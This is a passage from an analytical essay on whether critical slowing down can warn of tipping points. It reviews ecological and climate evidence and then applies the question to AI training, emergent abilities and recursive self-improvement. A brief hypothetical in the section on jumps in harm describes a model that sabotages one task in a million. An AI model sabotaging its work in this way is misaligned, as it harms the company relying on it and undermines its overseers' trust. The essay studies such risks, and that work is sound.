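Ditlevsen and Johnsen offer a check for this. If the strength of the disturbances, σ, stays constant, variance multiplied by the recovery rate, λ, always equals σ²/2, so variance and autocorrelation must both rise as recovery slows. They use this to criticise the study of past climate shifts, arguing that a rise in autocorrelation alone isn't a valid warning. It could accompany an approaching fold only if the disturbances weakened at exactly the right rate.

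Where natural disturbances are unsuitable, researchers can give the system a small push and time its recovery. This measures λ directly, but Lehnertz warns that researchers may not know in advance what counts as a small push, and that the test could trigger the transition.

Finally, the measurements must be close together in time. With λ = 1, measurements taken ten time units apart have an autocorrelation of almost zero. Even when λ has fallen to 0.2, the autocorrelation is only 0.14, so most of the slowing would go unnoticed. In the record of North Africa's drying, the points were almost a century apart, which Dakos and colleagues thought might be too far to capture how vegetation and the monsoon interact. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* describes the need for intense and continuous monitoring as the drawback of the lake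 experiment. Such monitoring may be impractical for many ecosystems.

The record must be long as well as dense, and waiting for data uses up warning time. In their 2023 study of the Atlantic, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen simulated a 140-year approach to the tipping point. A 50-year window could reliably show a rise in variance only if its midpoint fell within about 60 years of the tipping point. Collecting data for the second half of that window takes another 25 years, so the warning would come about 35 years before the tipping point. Detecting a rise in autocorrelation at the same point would have required a window of about 75 years.

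Even a long, dense record may track the wrong variable. In their 2026 paper, the same two researchers consider a measurement that combines a part of the system that is losing stability with a stable part. Suppose the stable part contributes ten times as much variance at the start. When the weakening part's variance doubles, the total rises by only 9%, from 11 units to 12. Even when the weakening part's variance has grown tenfold, just before the tipping point, the total hasn't doubled.

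## How often do tipping-point warnings fail or come too late?

Most evidence for critical slowing down comes from systems that researchers already knew had tipped. Anyone who has to act on this signal also needs to know how often it appears in systems that don't tip, and how much time remains before tipping in those that do.

### Signals from stable systems

In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) compared the study of past transitions to a criminal trial that reached the California Supreme Court in 1968. The defendant matched the description of the culprit, and an expert witness had calculated that the chance of a random person matching it was below one in 12 million. The court reversed the verdict. Among millions of people, an innocent person may match too, so the low probability didn't show that the defendant was probably guilty.

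Historical records pose the same problem, because researchers who search long records for collapses will pick out the rare cases in which a stable system collapsed by chance. To find out how this affects the indicators, Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They kept conditions constant, so the population was never approaching a tipping point, but in 266 runs random births and deaths took it below the critical size. They then computed variance and autocorrelation in the data from before each collapse, using a window half as long as the record, as Dakos and colleagues had done for past climates.

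Many of these runs showed much stronger upward trends than otherwise identical runs without a collapse. A population can reach the critical size by chance only if its losses come in quick succession, because otherwise it is pulled back towards equilibrium. During such a rapid decline, successive measurements resemble each other and lie far from the average, so both indicators rise even though recovery hasn't slowed.

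Boettiger and Hastings don't count these signals as hits, even though the populations did collapse, because a population is still likely to recover when the alarm is raised. They had more success with a stricter method, which fits an equation for a system approaching a fold and tests whether the data match it. It raised no false alarms in the 266 runs, though they warn that the bias may still affect it. Experiments avoid the problem because researchers keep all their replicates, including the ones in which nothing happened.

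Recovery can also really slow down before a gradual change. In *False alarms*, Wagner and Eisenman (2015) used a simplified climate model in which Arctic sea ice disappears smoothly as the planet warms, with no tipping point. The summer ice area's autocorrelation still rose. Its variance fell, so anyone following Ditlevsen and Johnsen's advice to require a rise in both would have dismissed the alarm. But Wagner and Eisenman also described a similar mechanism that could raise both indicators with no tipping point nearby.

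As Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues argue in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions* (2013), slower recovery shows that a system is becoming less stable, but the result may be a gradual change that people can reverse. Gradual changes can still do harm, as they did to the water fleas that dwindled to extinction, but a manager who responds to the warning may pay for emergency measures against a sudden collapse that doesn't come.

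### What rarity does to a good detector

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the event it looks for is rare. Suppose 5% of systems are going to tip, and a detector catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 20% of the rest. Among 1,000 systems, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will tip | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Won't tip | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

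Only 40 of the 230 alarms are true, or 17%. The detector is still useful, because an alarm raises the probability of a transition from 5% to 17%, and the absence of one lowers it to 1.3%. An alarm may justify closer monitoring or an inexpensive precaution, but it is a weak basis for closing a fishery. For half the alarms to be true, the detector would have to flag only about 4% of the stable systems while still catching 80% of the transitions.

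The same detector's alarms are true much more often in a typical experiment. If researchers push one lake towards a tipping point and leave another alone, half of their systems will tip, and 80% of the alarms will be true. A detector's record in experiments is therefore a poor guide to how often its alarms will be true in ordinary use, unless we also know how common transitions are there.

Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If a stable system has a 20% chance of setting off the detector at each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in five tests is about two in three. Tests on overlapping data aren't independent, so the real chance would be lower, but someone who monitors a system for years should still expect a few false alarms.

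### Transitions that arrive without a warning

Chance shocks can tip a system without warning. Ditlevsen and Johnsen searched a detailed ice-core record for signs that the climate's stable state was disappearing before the abrupt warmings of the last ice age. They found none, and concluded that random fluctuations had probably caused the warmings, which would make them very hard to predict. In Boettiger and Hastings's simulations, the warning indicators rose before many of the collapses, but not all. The rise was part of the same run of chance shocks that caused the collapse, so it came just beforehand.

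Fast change can also tip a system whose valley never disappears. Suppose the valley keeps its shape but moves sideways at speed c, as when a warming climate shifts the zone that suits a forest. The equation from the earlier example becomes

dx/dt = μ − (x − ct)²

If we measure the ball's position from the moving valley, as y = x − ct, this turns into

dy/dt = (μ − c) − y²

This is the earlier equation with μ replaced by μ − c. The ball lags behind the valley floor, and once c exceeds μ, it falls over the ridge behind it. With μ = 1, anyone who tested the system while the valley was still would find a healthy recovery rate of 2. If the valley then suddenly began to move at a speed of 1.2, the system would tip with no slowing beforehand. If the speed increased gradually, the recovery rate would fall as 2√(μ − c), giving the usual signal.

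Real systems may combine these mechanisms. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (Pavithran and Sujith, 2021) discusses epileptic seizures, which Scheffer hoped in 2008 could be predicted hours ahead. It cites later work by Wilkat and colleagues that found no evidence of critical slowing down before human seizures, perhaps because chance and fast change both play a part.

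Third, even when a system approaches an ordinary fold slowly, its stable parts can mask the warning signal until the system is very close to the tipping point, as Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen describe in their 2026 paper. They illustrate the delay with an alarm that sounds when an indicator is 50% above its starting level.

We can apply that rule to the earlier example, in which μ falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 1,000 days. The variance of the weakening part grows as 1/√μ. If the stable part contributes k times as much variance as the weakening part did at the start, the alarm sounds when

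1/√μ + k = 1.5 × (1 + k)

| Stable part's variance, relative to the weakening part's at the start | Day of the alarm | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 556 | 444 days |
| Equal | 750 | 250 days |
| 10 times as large | 976 | 24 days |
| 100 times as large | 999 | 9 hours |

The rows describe the same tipping point and differ only in what the observer measures. The figures also assume that the observer knows the variance exactly at every moment. In practice, estimating the variance requires a window of data, which would use up the 24 days and probably more. Anyone who calculated the date of the tipping point from such a mixture would put it too late. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that the absence of a signal doesn't rule out an approaching transition, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to treat the lack of a warning as permission to continue.

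### Hits and false alarms in lakes

Theory predicts critical slowing down more clearly for shallow lakes than for the other ecosystems covered by the review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, so lakes should be a fair test of the method. In *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016) chose five lakes with well-documented sudden shifts. They assembled 16 records of variables such as water clarity and the amount of a particular species, each ending at a shift. They computed four indicators for each record, including autocorrelation and standard deviation, giving 64 cases.

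The indicators failed to move in the expected direction in 44% of the cases. At least one of the four gave a warning in 14 of the 16 records, between one year and more than ten years ahead, but if each indicator were an independent coin toss, we would expect a warning in 15. The indicators aren't independent, so this comparison is rough. Still, autocorrelation rose in ten records and standard deviation in nine, and both rose in only five, about as many as we would expect if they were unrelated.

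Gsell and colleagues also compared the trends with those in artificial records that had no approaching transition. Only three of the 64 trends stood out in more than half of the comparisons. The researchers had chosen some of the best-monitored lakes available and selected the variables using expert knowledge of what had caused each shift. A manager watching an unfamiliar lake would have neither advantage. However, the researchers couldn't prove that all the shifts were true critical transitions, and missing other kinds of change wouldn't count against the method, which was never meant to detect them.

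O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, also tested the indicators where no critical transition followed. They examined plant-like and animal plankton separately in nine lakes, and only four of the 18 groups appeared to have gone through a critical transition. Several others had changed abruptly in some other way. In total, 44 records led up to a critical transition and 242 didn't.

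O'Brien and colleagues prepared the data in the way that best suited each method, so their results are close to a best case. The most successful approach, which combined records of several kinds of plankton and added new data step by step, classified 59% of cases correctly with monthly data and 71% with yearly data, but both uncertainty ranges included 50%, the level expected by chance. The classic method, which uses a moving window on a single record, classified 29% of cases correctly with yearly data, which is worse than chance.

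They also tested EWSNet, a machine-learning model trained to recognise approaching transitions. The table compares its results with those of the best all-round indicator. The last column is again based on the assumption that 5% of systems are going to tip.

| Detector | Transitions caught | Other records wrongly flagged | Share of alarms that would be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWSNet, unscaled training data, monthly | 92% | 80% | 6% |
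| EWSNet, unscaled training data, yearly | 88% | 94% | 5% |
| EWSNet, scaled training data, monthly | 12% | 23% | 3% |
| EWSNet, scaled training data, yearly | 8% | 3% | 12% |
| Best all-round indicator, monthly | 62% | 51% | 6% |
| Best all-round indicator, yearly | 70% | 48% | 7% |

This version of EWSNet flagged 92% of transitions, but it also flagged most of the other records, so its alarms would carry almost no information. Rescaling the training data made EWSNet's warnings rare. The version whose alarms were most often correct missed more than nine in ten transitions.

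### A test on beehives

The most recent field test, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, November 2026), analysed ten beehives in northern Italy. Five were heavily infested with parasitic mites and collapsed. Beekeepers treated the other five, the comparison group, which survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes. Temperature matters because strong colonies keep their hives warm and steady.

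Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the hives that later failed, as the theory predicts, but often in the healthy ones too. Proverbio and colleagues scored each indicator by how well it separated the two groups, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With daily averages, variance scored 0.32 and autocorrelation 0.48. With the full 20-minute data, they scored 0.53 and 0.38. Average temperature, which falls as a colony weakens, was the best indicator, scoring 0.57 with daily averages and 0.66 with the full data.

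Even that was of limited use, because the alarm eventually sounded for all ten hives when the researchers chose the level that best separated the groups and applied it to the 20-minute data. It sounded 17 to 38 days before a marked change in temperature in four of the hives that collapsed, but also 19 to 31 days before a similar change in three of the healthy ones. These figures are only a rough guide because there were so few hives and no exact dates of collapse.

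Simulations suggested one reason for the poor results. In Proverbio and colleagues' model of a colony, critical slowing down occurs, but a year of data never produced a lasting, statistically significant signal, however often they sampled. In a simulation of more than 27 years, the signal took about four years to emerge, while mites can destroy a colony within one or two years. A system can therefore slow down before it collapses without the slowing being detectable in time.

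### Is there time to act?

Whether a correct warning helps depends on how quickly people can change whatever is driving the system towards its tipping point. *Turning back from the brink* (Biggs, Carpenter and Brock, 2009) examines this with a model of a lake fishery that can collapse from too much angling or from building along the shore. Managers can cut angling quickly, but shoreline building destroys habitat that takes decades to restore.

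If angling was the cause, managers could wait until the collapse had begun and still prevent it. Environmental Research Web (2009) reported that if shoreline building was the cause, restoration had to start at least 45 years before the onset of the shift. The indicators showed large increases only once the shift had begun, which was decades too late to prevent a collapse caused by shoreline building.

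In the terms used for AI thresholds, the two cases had similar warning times but different response times. Pausing a training run is more like banning angling, while inventing a new safeguard is more like restoring a shoreline. The Stockholm Resilience Centre (2010) concluded that managers shouldn't wait for evidence of harm before acting. Biggs and colleagues also recommended that researchers define critical levels for the indicators instead of looking for changes in them, and that societies learn to respond faster.

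Warnings also get shorter when conditions change faster. Pavithran and Sujith measured this in a metre-long tube with air flowing through it and a heated wire mesh inside. When the heating power reaches about 600 watts, small random vibrations can give way to loud, self-sustaining oscillations, the kind that can damage rocket and gas turbine engines. They raised the voltage at different speeds and recorded how far ahead of the oscillations each indicator crossed a fixed alarm level.

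Variance rose only when the oscillations began, so it gave practically no warning. Autocorrelation rose well before they began. The Hurst exponent, a measure of how far a signal's fluctuations persist over time, fell well before they began, because it approaches zero as vibrations become regular. For these two, warning time shrank with the speed r at which the voltage rose:

warning time ∝ r^(−0.76) for autocorrelation, and r^(−0.84) for the Hurst exponent

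Doubling the speed therefore left 56% to 59% of the warning time, and a tenfold increase left 14% to 17%. If the alarm had always sounded at the same distance from the tipping point, doubling the speed would have halved the warning time. The actual loss was slightly smaller because the system took time to react. At one of the faster speeds, the oscillations started about 470 watts past where they would have started under very slow heating. Pavithran and Sujith conclude that at very fast speeds, the warning may leave too little time to act.

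The exponents come from one apparatus, and the researchers' own mathematical model of it produced different ones. But the direction is what we would expect, since a safety buffer of fixed size lasts half as long if progress is twice as fast. A warning time measured while change is slow is therefore a poor guide to the warning time once it speeds up.

In at least one experiment, a warning came early enough for people to prevent the event. Pace and colleagues (2017), in *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings*, slowly added nutrients to a lake and stopped once its warning indicators passed boundaries set in advance. The algae soon declined to a level similar to that in an untreated lake nearby. A third lake, where the researchers kept adding nutrients, developed a large bloom. According to the University of Virginia, where Pace works, the warnings came more than two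 weeks before the bloom.

Two weeks was enough because the researchers controlled the supply of nutrients and could turn it off at once. Outside an experiment, a lake's nutrients may come from hundreds of farms. Pace said in *Scientists develop method to warn of toxic algae blooms before they develop* (2016) that "it would be better to reduce nutrient inputs from the start". Warning times also vary widely. The conference abstract *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* covers five blooms over six lake-years (a lake-year is one lake observed for one year). At least one indicator gave warning of four of the five blooms, between one and 61 days ahead.

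### What defenders of the method reply

Defenders can point out that the method has done well where researchers controlled the conditions and measured often. The best examples are the whole-lake experiments, including those by Carpenter, Pace and their colleagues. *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation* (Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) found signals before a bloom in how algae varied from place to place within a lake, and no such change in an untreated lake. Many of the failures come from records that people collected weekly or monthly for other purposes. *Testing early warning signals for crises, in lakes* (Gsell and colleagues, 2016) argued that daily or even hourly measurements would make the signals more effective.

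More frequent measurements would probably help in many lakes, but they weren't enough for the beehives. Going from daily averages to measurements every 20 minutes improved the score for variance only to about chance, and worsened the score for autocorrelation. The fluctuations in hive temperature were themselves strongly correlated over time, which hides the warning signal at any measurement frequency.

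Another suggestion, from the study *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts*, is to use several indicators together. When the study applied several to monitoring data from before a major shift in the central Baltic Sea, some gave a clear warning and others a weak one or none. Letting any one indicator set off the alarm reduces the risk of missing a transition but increases the number of false alarms. Requiring several to agree has the opposite effect, and in the lakes Gsell studied, they seldom agreed.

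Scheffer, whose 2009 review had done much to popularise the method, gave up part of the original claim. He told Resource (2017), the magazine of Wageningen University, that nobody can ever predict a shift, because chance plays a part in it. Researchers can measure whether a system is losing or gaining strength, so his group now spoke of "indicators of resilience" instead of early warnings. O'Brien and colleagues also favour measures of stability, partly because these are useful in systems that have no tipping point. This claim is easier to defend, and such measures can help people decide which of a hundred lakes to look after first. But people can't tell from a measure of resilience when to act, which is what they need an alarm for.

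Some researchers think warnings can be useful despite false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues allow that EWSNet has merit if missing a transition does more harm than intervening unnecessarily. Proverbio and colleagues think even an unreliable alert could help a beekeeper if it came a month early and led to preventive treatment. Both arguments hold when the response costs little. However, if a detector flags nearly every system, its owner might as well treat them all from the start and save the cost of monitoring.

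The most ambitious reply is that machine learning can find patterns that variance and autocorrelation miss. In *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions*, Dylewsky, Kéfi and colleagues (2025) tested this on three simulated systems, two that resemble dryland vegetation turning to desert and one that models a magnet. They trained neural networks on one or more of the systems, then tested the networks on new runs of the same systems and on systems not used in training.

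They scored the networks with a measure that combines the share of transitions caught and the share of alarms that were correct. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scores about 0.5. The networks did very well on the systems they were trained on. On other systems, the results ranged from nearly as good to no better than guessing, depending on which system the network was trained on and which it was tested on. For example, a network trained on one of the vegetation models worked well on the other, but a network trained on the second didn't work well on the first.

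Accuracy also fell as lead time grew. On unfamiliar systems, predictions were no better than guesses once the lead time reached about 200 simulation steps, while on familiar systems they remained useful much further ahead. The networks could usually tell abrupt transitions from gradual ones on systems they had trained on, but not consistently on others. Making this distinction would remove one source of false alarms.

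Two features of the test make these figures look better than they should. Half of the simulated records led to a transition, so a much smaller share of alarms would be correct if transitions were rare. Dylewsky and colleagues also measured lead time back from the steepest part of each shift, when the change was well under way, so the time left to prevent it was shorter than the stated lead. The networks gave the longest warnings only for systems whose transitions they had been trained on many times in simulation. Getting equally long warnings of an unprecedented transition would require a simulation that closely matches the real system.

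## Does dangerous autonomy arrive as a tipping point?

An AI system could become dangerously autonomous during a single training run, over several generations of models, or through a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The table compares each process with the conditions that must hold for critical slowing down to give warning. "Forcing" means the change in outside conditions that pushes a system towards its tipping point.

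| Condition | A single training run | A succession of models | AI speeding up AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | A plateau on which the model stops improving | None, since a gain in ability doesn't fade away | None, only a path of steady growth |
| Slow forcing | Often none, because the settings stay fixed | More computing power and better algorithms, added in large steps | AI's own growing share of the research |
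| Small disturbances | The random choice of training examples for each update | Luck in training, minor discoveries | Breakthroughs and setbacks, not always small |
| Frequent measurements | As many as the developer wants | A few models a year | A few estimates a year |

A training run fits best, because a model can settle in one place and stay there.

### Stuck on a plateau

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors. Sometimes the loss barely changes for a long time and then drops suddenly. The best-known example is grokking, in which a model at first does well only on its training examples, then much later abruptly learns the general rule.

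Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, explain this with valleys and ridges like those used to describe a lake with two stable states. They used networks of 170 weights, simple enough that they could calculate where the valleys were. In the shallower valley, a network had learned only one of the two features in the data, and in the deeper valley it had learned both. A network with random starting weights reached the deeper valley after about 10 passes through the data. A network that they started in the shallower valley stayed there for about 5,500 passes before jumping to the deeper one.

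The disturbances come from the small random batch of examples behind each update. If B is the batch size and η the size of each adjustment, the average wait τ follows

ln τ = a + bB/η

where a and b are constants. Larger batches average out the noise and smaller adjustments weaken it, so the network waits longer for a push that carries it over the ridge.

The valley doesn't change during the wait, because the settings stay fixed. If this account is right, there should be no critical slowing down before the jump. A long wait also doesn't mean that the jump is near, since the jump is about equally likely at every moment.

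Other researchers think grokking does have measurable precursors. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) treats it as a critical point that shows up in the pattern of weight updates. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports a geometric measure that rose before the jump in every run where its onset was detectable. Neither signal is a slowdown in recovery, so both could exist even if Ersoy and Wiesner are right about the noise.

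*Entropy Collapse* (Truong and Truong, 2025) makes the broader claim that a whole class of feedback-driven systems collapses without critical slowing down. Its main AI example is a model that loses variety as it trains on its own output. But the paper's own stability calculation does show critical slowing down. With 0.3% outside data, a small disturbance takes about six rounds of training to halve when the feedback strength is 0.9, and about 231 rounds when it is 1.0, just short of the threshold of 1.003. Hardly anyone would run enough rounds to see this, though.

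Most of this evidence comes from toy networks, and some training has no plateau. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (Hu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning in a language model of 1.5 billion parameters with two much simpler systems. All three improved quickly at first and slowly afterwards.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues started a debate in 2022 about whether abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and it appears abruptly beyond a certain scale. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models score no better than chance on tests of such an ability until they reach a certain size, then score far better.

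Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might come from the scoring. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right:

| Reliability on each step | Chance of completing all 50 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |

Steady progress on single steps would look like almost nothing and then a leap if only completed tasks were counted. A pass mark has the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows this with a hidden score that rises smoothly but appears as a sudden change when it crosses the mark.

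For dangerous autonomy, though, the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. A cyberattack that fails at step 40 may do little harm, so the danger can rise steeply even if the underlying skill improves gradually. If Schaeffer's argument is right, reliability on single steps could still provide early warning.

By late 2026 the dispute had not been fully settled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all of the reported jumps. Researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous scores and in models' internal representations.

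Some of the best evidence comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers examined language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten copies of each size that had different random starting weights. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability that a model gave to the correct next token (a word or part of a word) is a continuous score, yet it stayed very low for much of training and then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next.

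The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier parts of a text. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version could do the task too. The timing of the jump varied between models of the same size, and some small models never learned the task. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it.

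This shows that some jumps are real, at least for simple skills in small models. A developer therefore can't infer much from one model's failure, because the same model trained from different starting weights might have succeeded. The loss curve may not reveal a jump either. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports that the words produced by a model of 3.6 million parameters changed abruptly, but the loss curve didn't show the change.

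Even if a jump in ability is real, developers build on the improvement when an unusually good model appears. Ability therefore doesn't drift back to its old level, so there is no recovery time to measure, as there would be in a lake.

How suddenly AI systems become autonomous may depend on how the necessary skills fit together. Working alone for days probably takes many of them. If a system gains these skills at different times, its autonomy may rise smoothly, but if lacking one skill keeps it from using the rest, gaining that skill could cause a jump.

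### When AI speeds up its own development

Automated research could produce abrupt change even if every individual skill improved smoothly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from a standard economic model of research. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, so that doubling A halves the computing power needed for a given result. Then

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The number β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A grows. With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate falls over time.

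Now suppose AI can do research as well as people can. The amount of labour becomes L = CA, where C is computing power, because more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. If C stays constant, the equation becomes

dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β

The outcome depends on whether the benefit of extra researchers, λ, exceeds the growing difficulty of the work, β. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next four go as follows:

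| r | Length of each doubling, in months | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | 135 | The growth rate falls |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 | Growth stays exponential |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 34 | The acceleration sustains itself |

After a year, all three cases have doubled once, so an observer who knew only the total gain couldn't tell them apart.

With r = 1.5, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 41 months. Real development can't happen that fast, because designing, training and testing each new system takes time. But a minimum time per generation doesn't limit how much efficiency grows in each one. If each generation raises efficiency from A to A + A², efficiency goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. The step from 6 to 42 is sevenfold, large enough for a single new model to cross a sixfold safety buffer.

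Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to find out which case applies. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, one that needs no additional people or chips, is

return to research × research gain from ability × ability gain from efficiency > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. For ability they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A model gains about 6.5 points when efficiency grows 2.7-fold. The middle factor therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, must make research at least 15% more productive.

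Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Over 16 points, a gain of 9% per point compounds to that total, so the feedback loop was only about 60% as strong as it needed to be for a tipping point.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, and research also depends on computing power, so the true average may be well below 9%. But the average wouldn't show whether the gain per point has risen recently. If engineers had been only 1.1 times as productive halfway through those 16 points, the same fourfold gain would mean more than 17% a point over the last eight, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration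 in the near future.

An acceleration could also start and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45%, and further improvements can never bring the total cut above 50%.

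A shortage of computing power for experiments could also stall the loop. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies to estimate how far extra research labour can make up for such a shortage, but their two models gave conflicting answers. When the economics paper first came out in July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who helped write it, said in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any of the bottlenecks wasn't overwhelming and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

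### Growth that never comes to rest

Unlike a lake, the research loop has no resting state. Research is already progressing and may speed up. As r rises past 1, the rate of progress changes smoothly, so progress need not pause or slow down before it takes off.

Recovery from small disturbances does slow down, however, if we measure them relative to A's expected path. Suppose a lucky discovery puts A 1% ahead of that path, and let g be the growth rate of A. When r is below 1, the lead fades at a rate of (1 − r)g, which approaches zero as r approaches 1. Above 1, the lead widens. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model that includes the delay between an improvement and its effect on later research.

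This signal would be almost impossible to use. If efficiency triples every year and r = 0.5, half of the lead takes 15 months to fade. At r = 0.9, it takes more than six years. Nobody could watch enough disturbances fade to notice the difference, and nobody knows exactly what path A would have followed without them. The forcing also depends on the system itself. In the lake experiment, researchers chose how fast to add bass, but here any gain in ability strengthens the force that drives ability upwards.

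Burtsev's model poses another problem for capability thresholds. The loop amplifies itself when each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, after allowing for the growing difficulty of research. Burtsev calls the number of further improvements a reproduction number, and it can pass 1 at different levels of ability. Two companies with equally capable models could be on opposite sides of 1 if one is better at getting AI's discoveries into its next model. Just above 1, amplification can be so slow that it looks like ordinary progress.

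Even a company that measured its own reproduction number could miss the transition. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements at the same company and 0.4 at the other. Neither company's internal loop sustains itself, but their combined reproduction number is 1.1, so the loop across both companies does. Feedback can also be dangerous when the number stays below 1. In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, a loop that never sustained itself brought superintelligence forward by about 22 years.

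### A jump in ability or a jump in harm

The harm a model can do also depends on what people let it access and how much they use it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies may not hand research over to AI as soon as it can do the work as well as people at the same cost, for example because of regulation. Burtsev adds that a shortage of chips or electricity can stop people from deploying an ability that the software already makes possible. In these cases, harm comes later than ability, which gives people more time to respond.

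The delay can also mislead. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising algorithms, from the broad ones that affect the economy. The research loop needs only the narrow ones, so progress inside AI companies could accelerate while the wider economy hardly changed. Anyone who waited for economic effects would then get the warning late.

Harm can also jump without a jump in ability. Suppose a model sabotages its work in one task out of a million. At 10,000 tasks a day, a company should expect one act of sabotage every 100 days. At a million tasks a day, it should expect one every day from the same model. Use can grow this fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But a company decides how many tasks and permissions to give a model, so it can see this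 kind of jump coming without a tipping-point signal.

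## Can the emergence of an ability be forecast during training?

A developer can save and inspect a model hundreds of times during one training run, so training is a good time to look for early signs of a new ability. Some jumps in ability may come without critical slowing down, so researchers have looked for precursors, internal structures that form before an ability and help produce it. The precursor they understand best is the one for continuing a repeated pattern, a simple skill.

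### How a model learns to copy

If a text mentions "Mrs Okafor" once and the word "Mrs" appears again a page later, a good model will predict "Okafor". It does this with an induction head, one of the small units that make up its attention mechanism. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) explains that an induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

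*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) explains how an induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. The previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Okafor" also contains the information that "Mrs" came just before. When the model reaches the second "Mrs", the induction head finds the match and copies "Okafor". The induction head would have nothing to match without the previous-token head, so the formation of the previous-token head can serve as a warning.

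Induction heads form abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes 2022 work by Olsson and colleagues, whose models formed them between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training and became much better at using earlier text at the same time. When the researchers built the previous-token head's contribution into the model's design, deeper models improved sooner, and even one-layer models improved, which they otherwise never do. This is good evidence that the precursor helps cause the ability.

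### Thirty runs of the same model

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested how well this precursor predicts when a model will learn to copy. Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an invented language with repeated sequences. The runs differed only in their random seed, the number that determines chance elements such as a model's starting weights.

Howe also trained 15 models that couldn't learn the skill. Ten were trained on the same language without repetition, and five had only one layer. These runs, which Howe calls "manufactured negatives", show how often the alarm sounds when no ability follows. The records of past climate shifts had no such comparison group.

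The alarm sounded when a score for previous-token attention passed a fixed level. In all 30 runs, it sounded before the model learned to copy, by a median of 975 training steps, or about 15% of training. Howe found a rank correlation of 0.977 between alarm times and emergence times, where 1 would mean that the models learned to copy in exactly the order in which their alarms sounded.

A rule based on the training loss had the same rank correlation, but its median lead was only 50 steps, even though Howe chose the best loss level in hindsight. The loss rule was detecting a jump that had already begun. Howe had planned to compare the rules by rank correlation alone, which would have made them look equally good, and now argues that researchers should always report the lead as well. The models' slight early improvements at copying were no use for predicting when the ability would emerge, with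 a correlation of −0.03.

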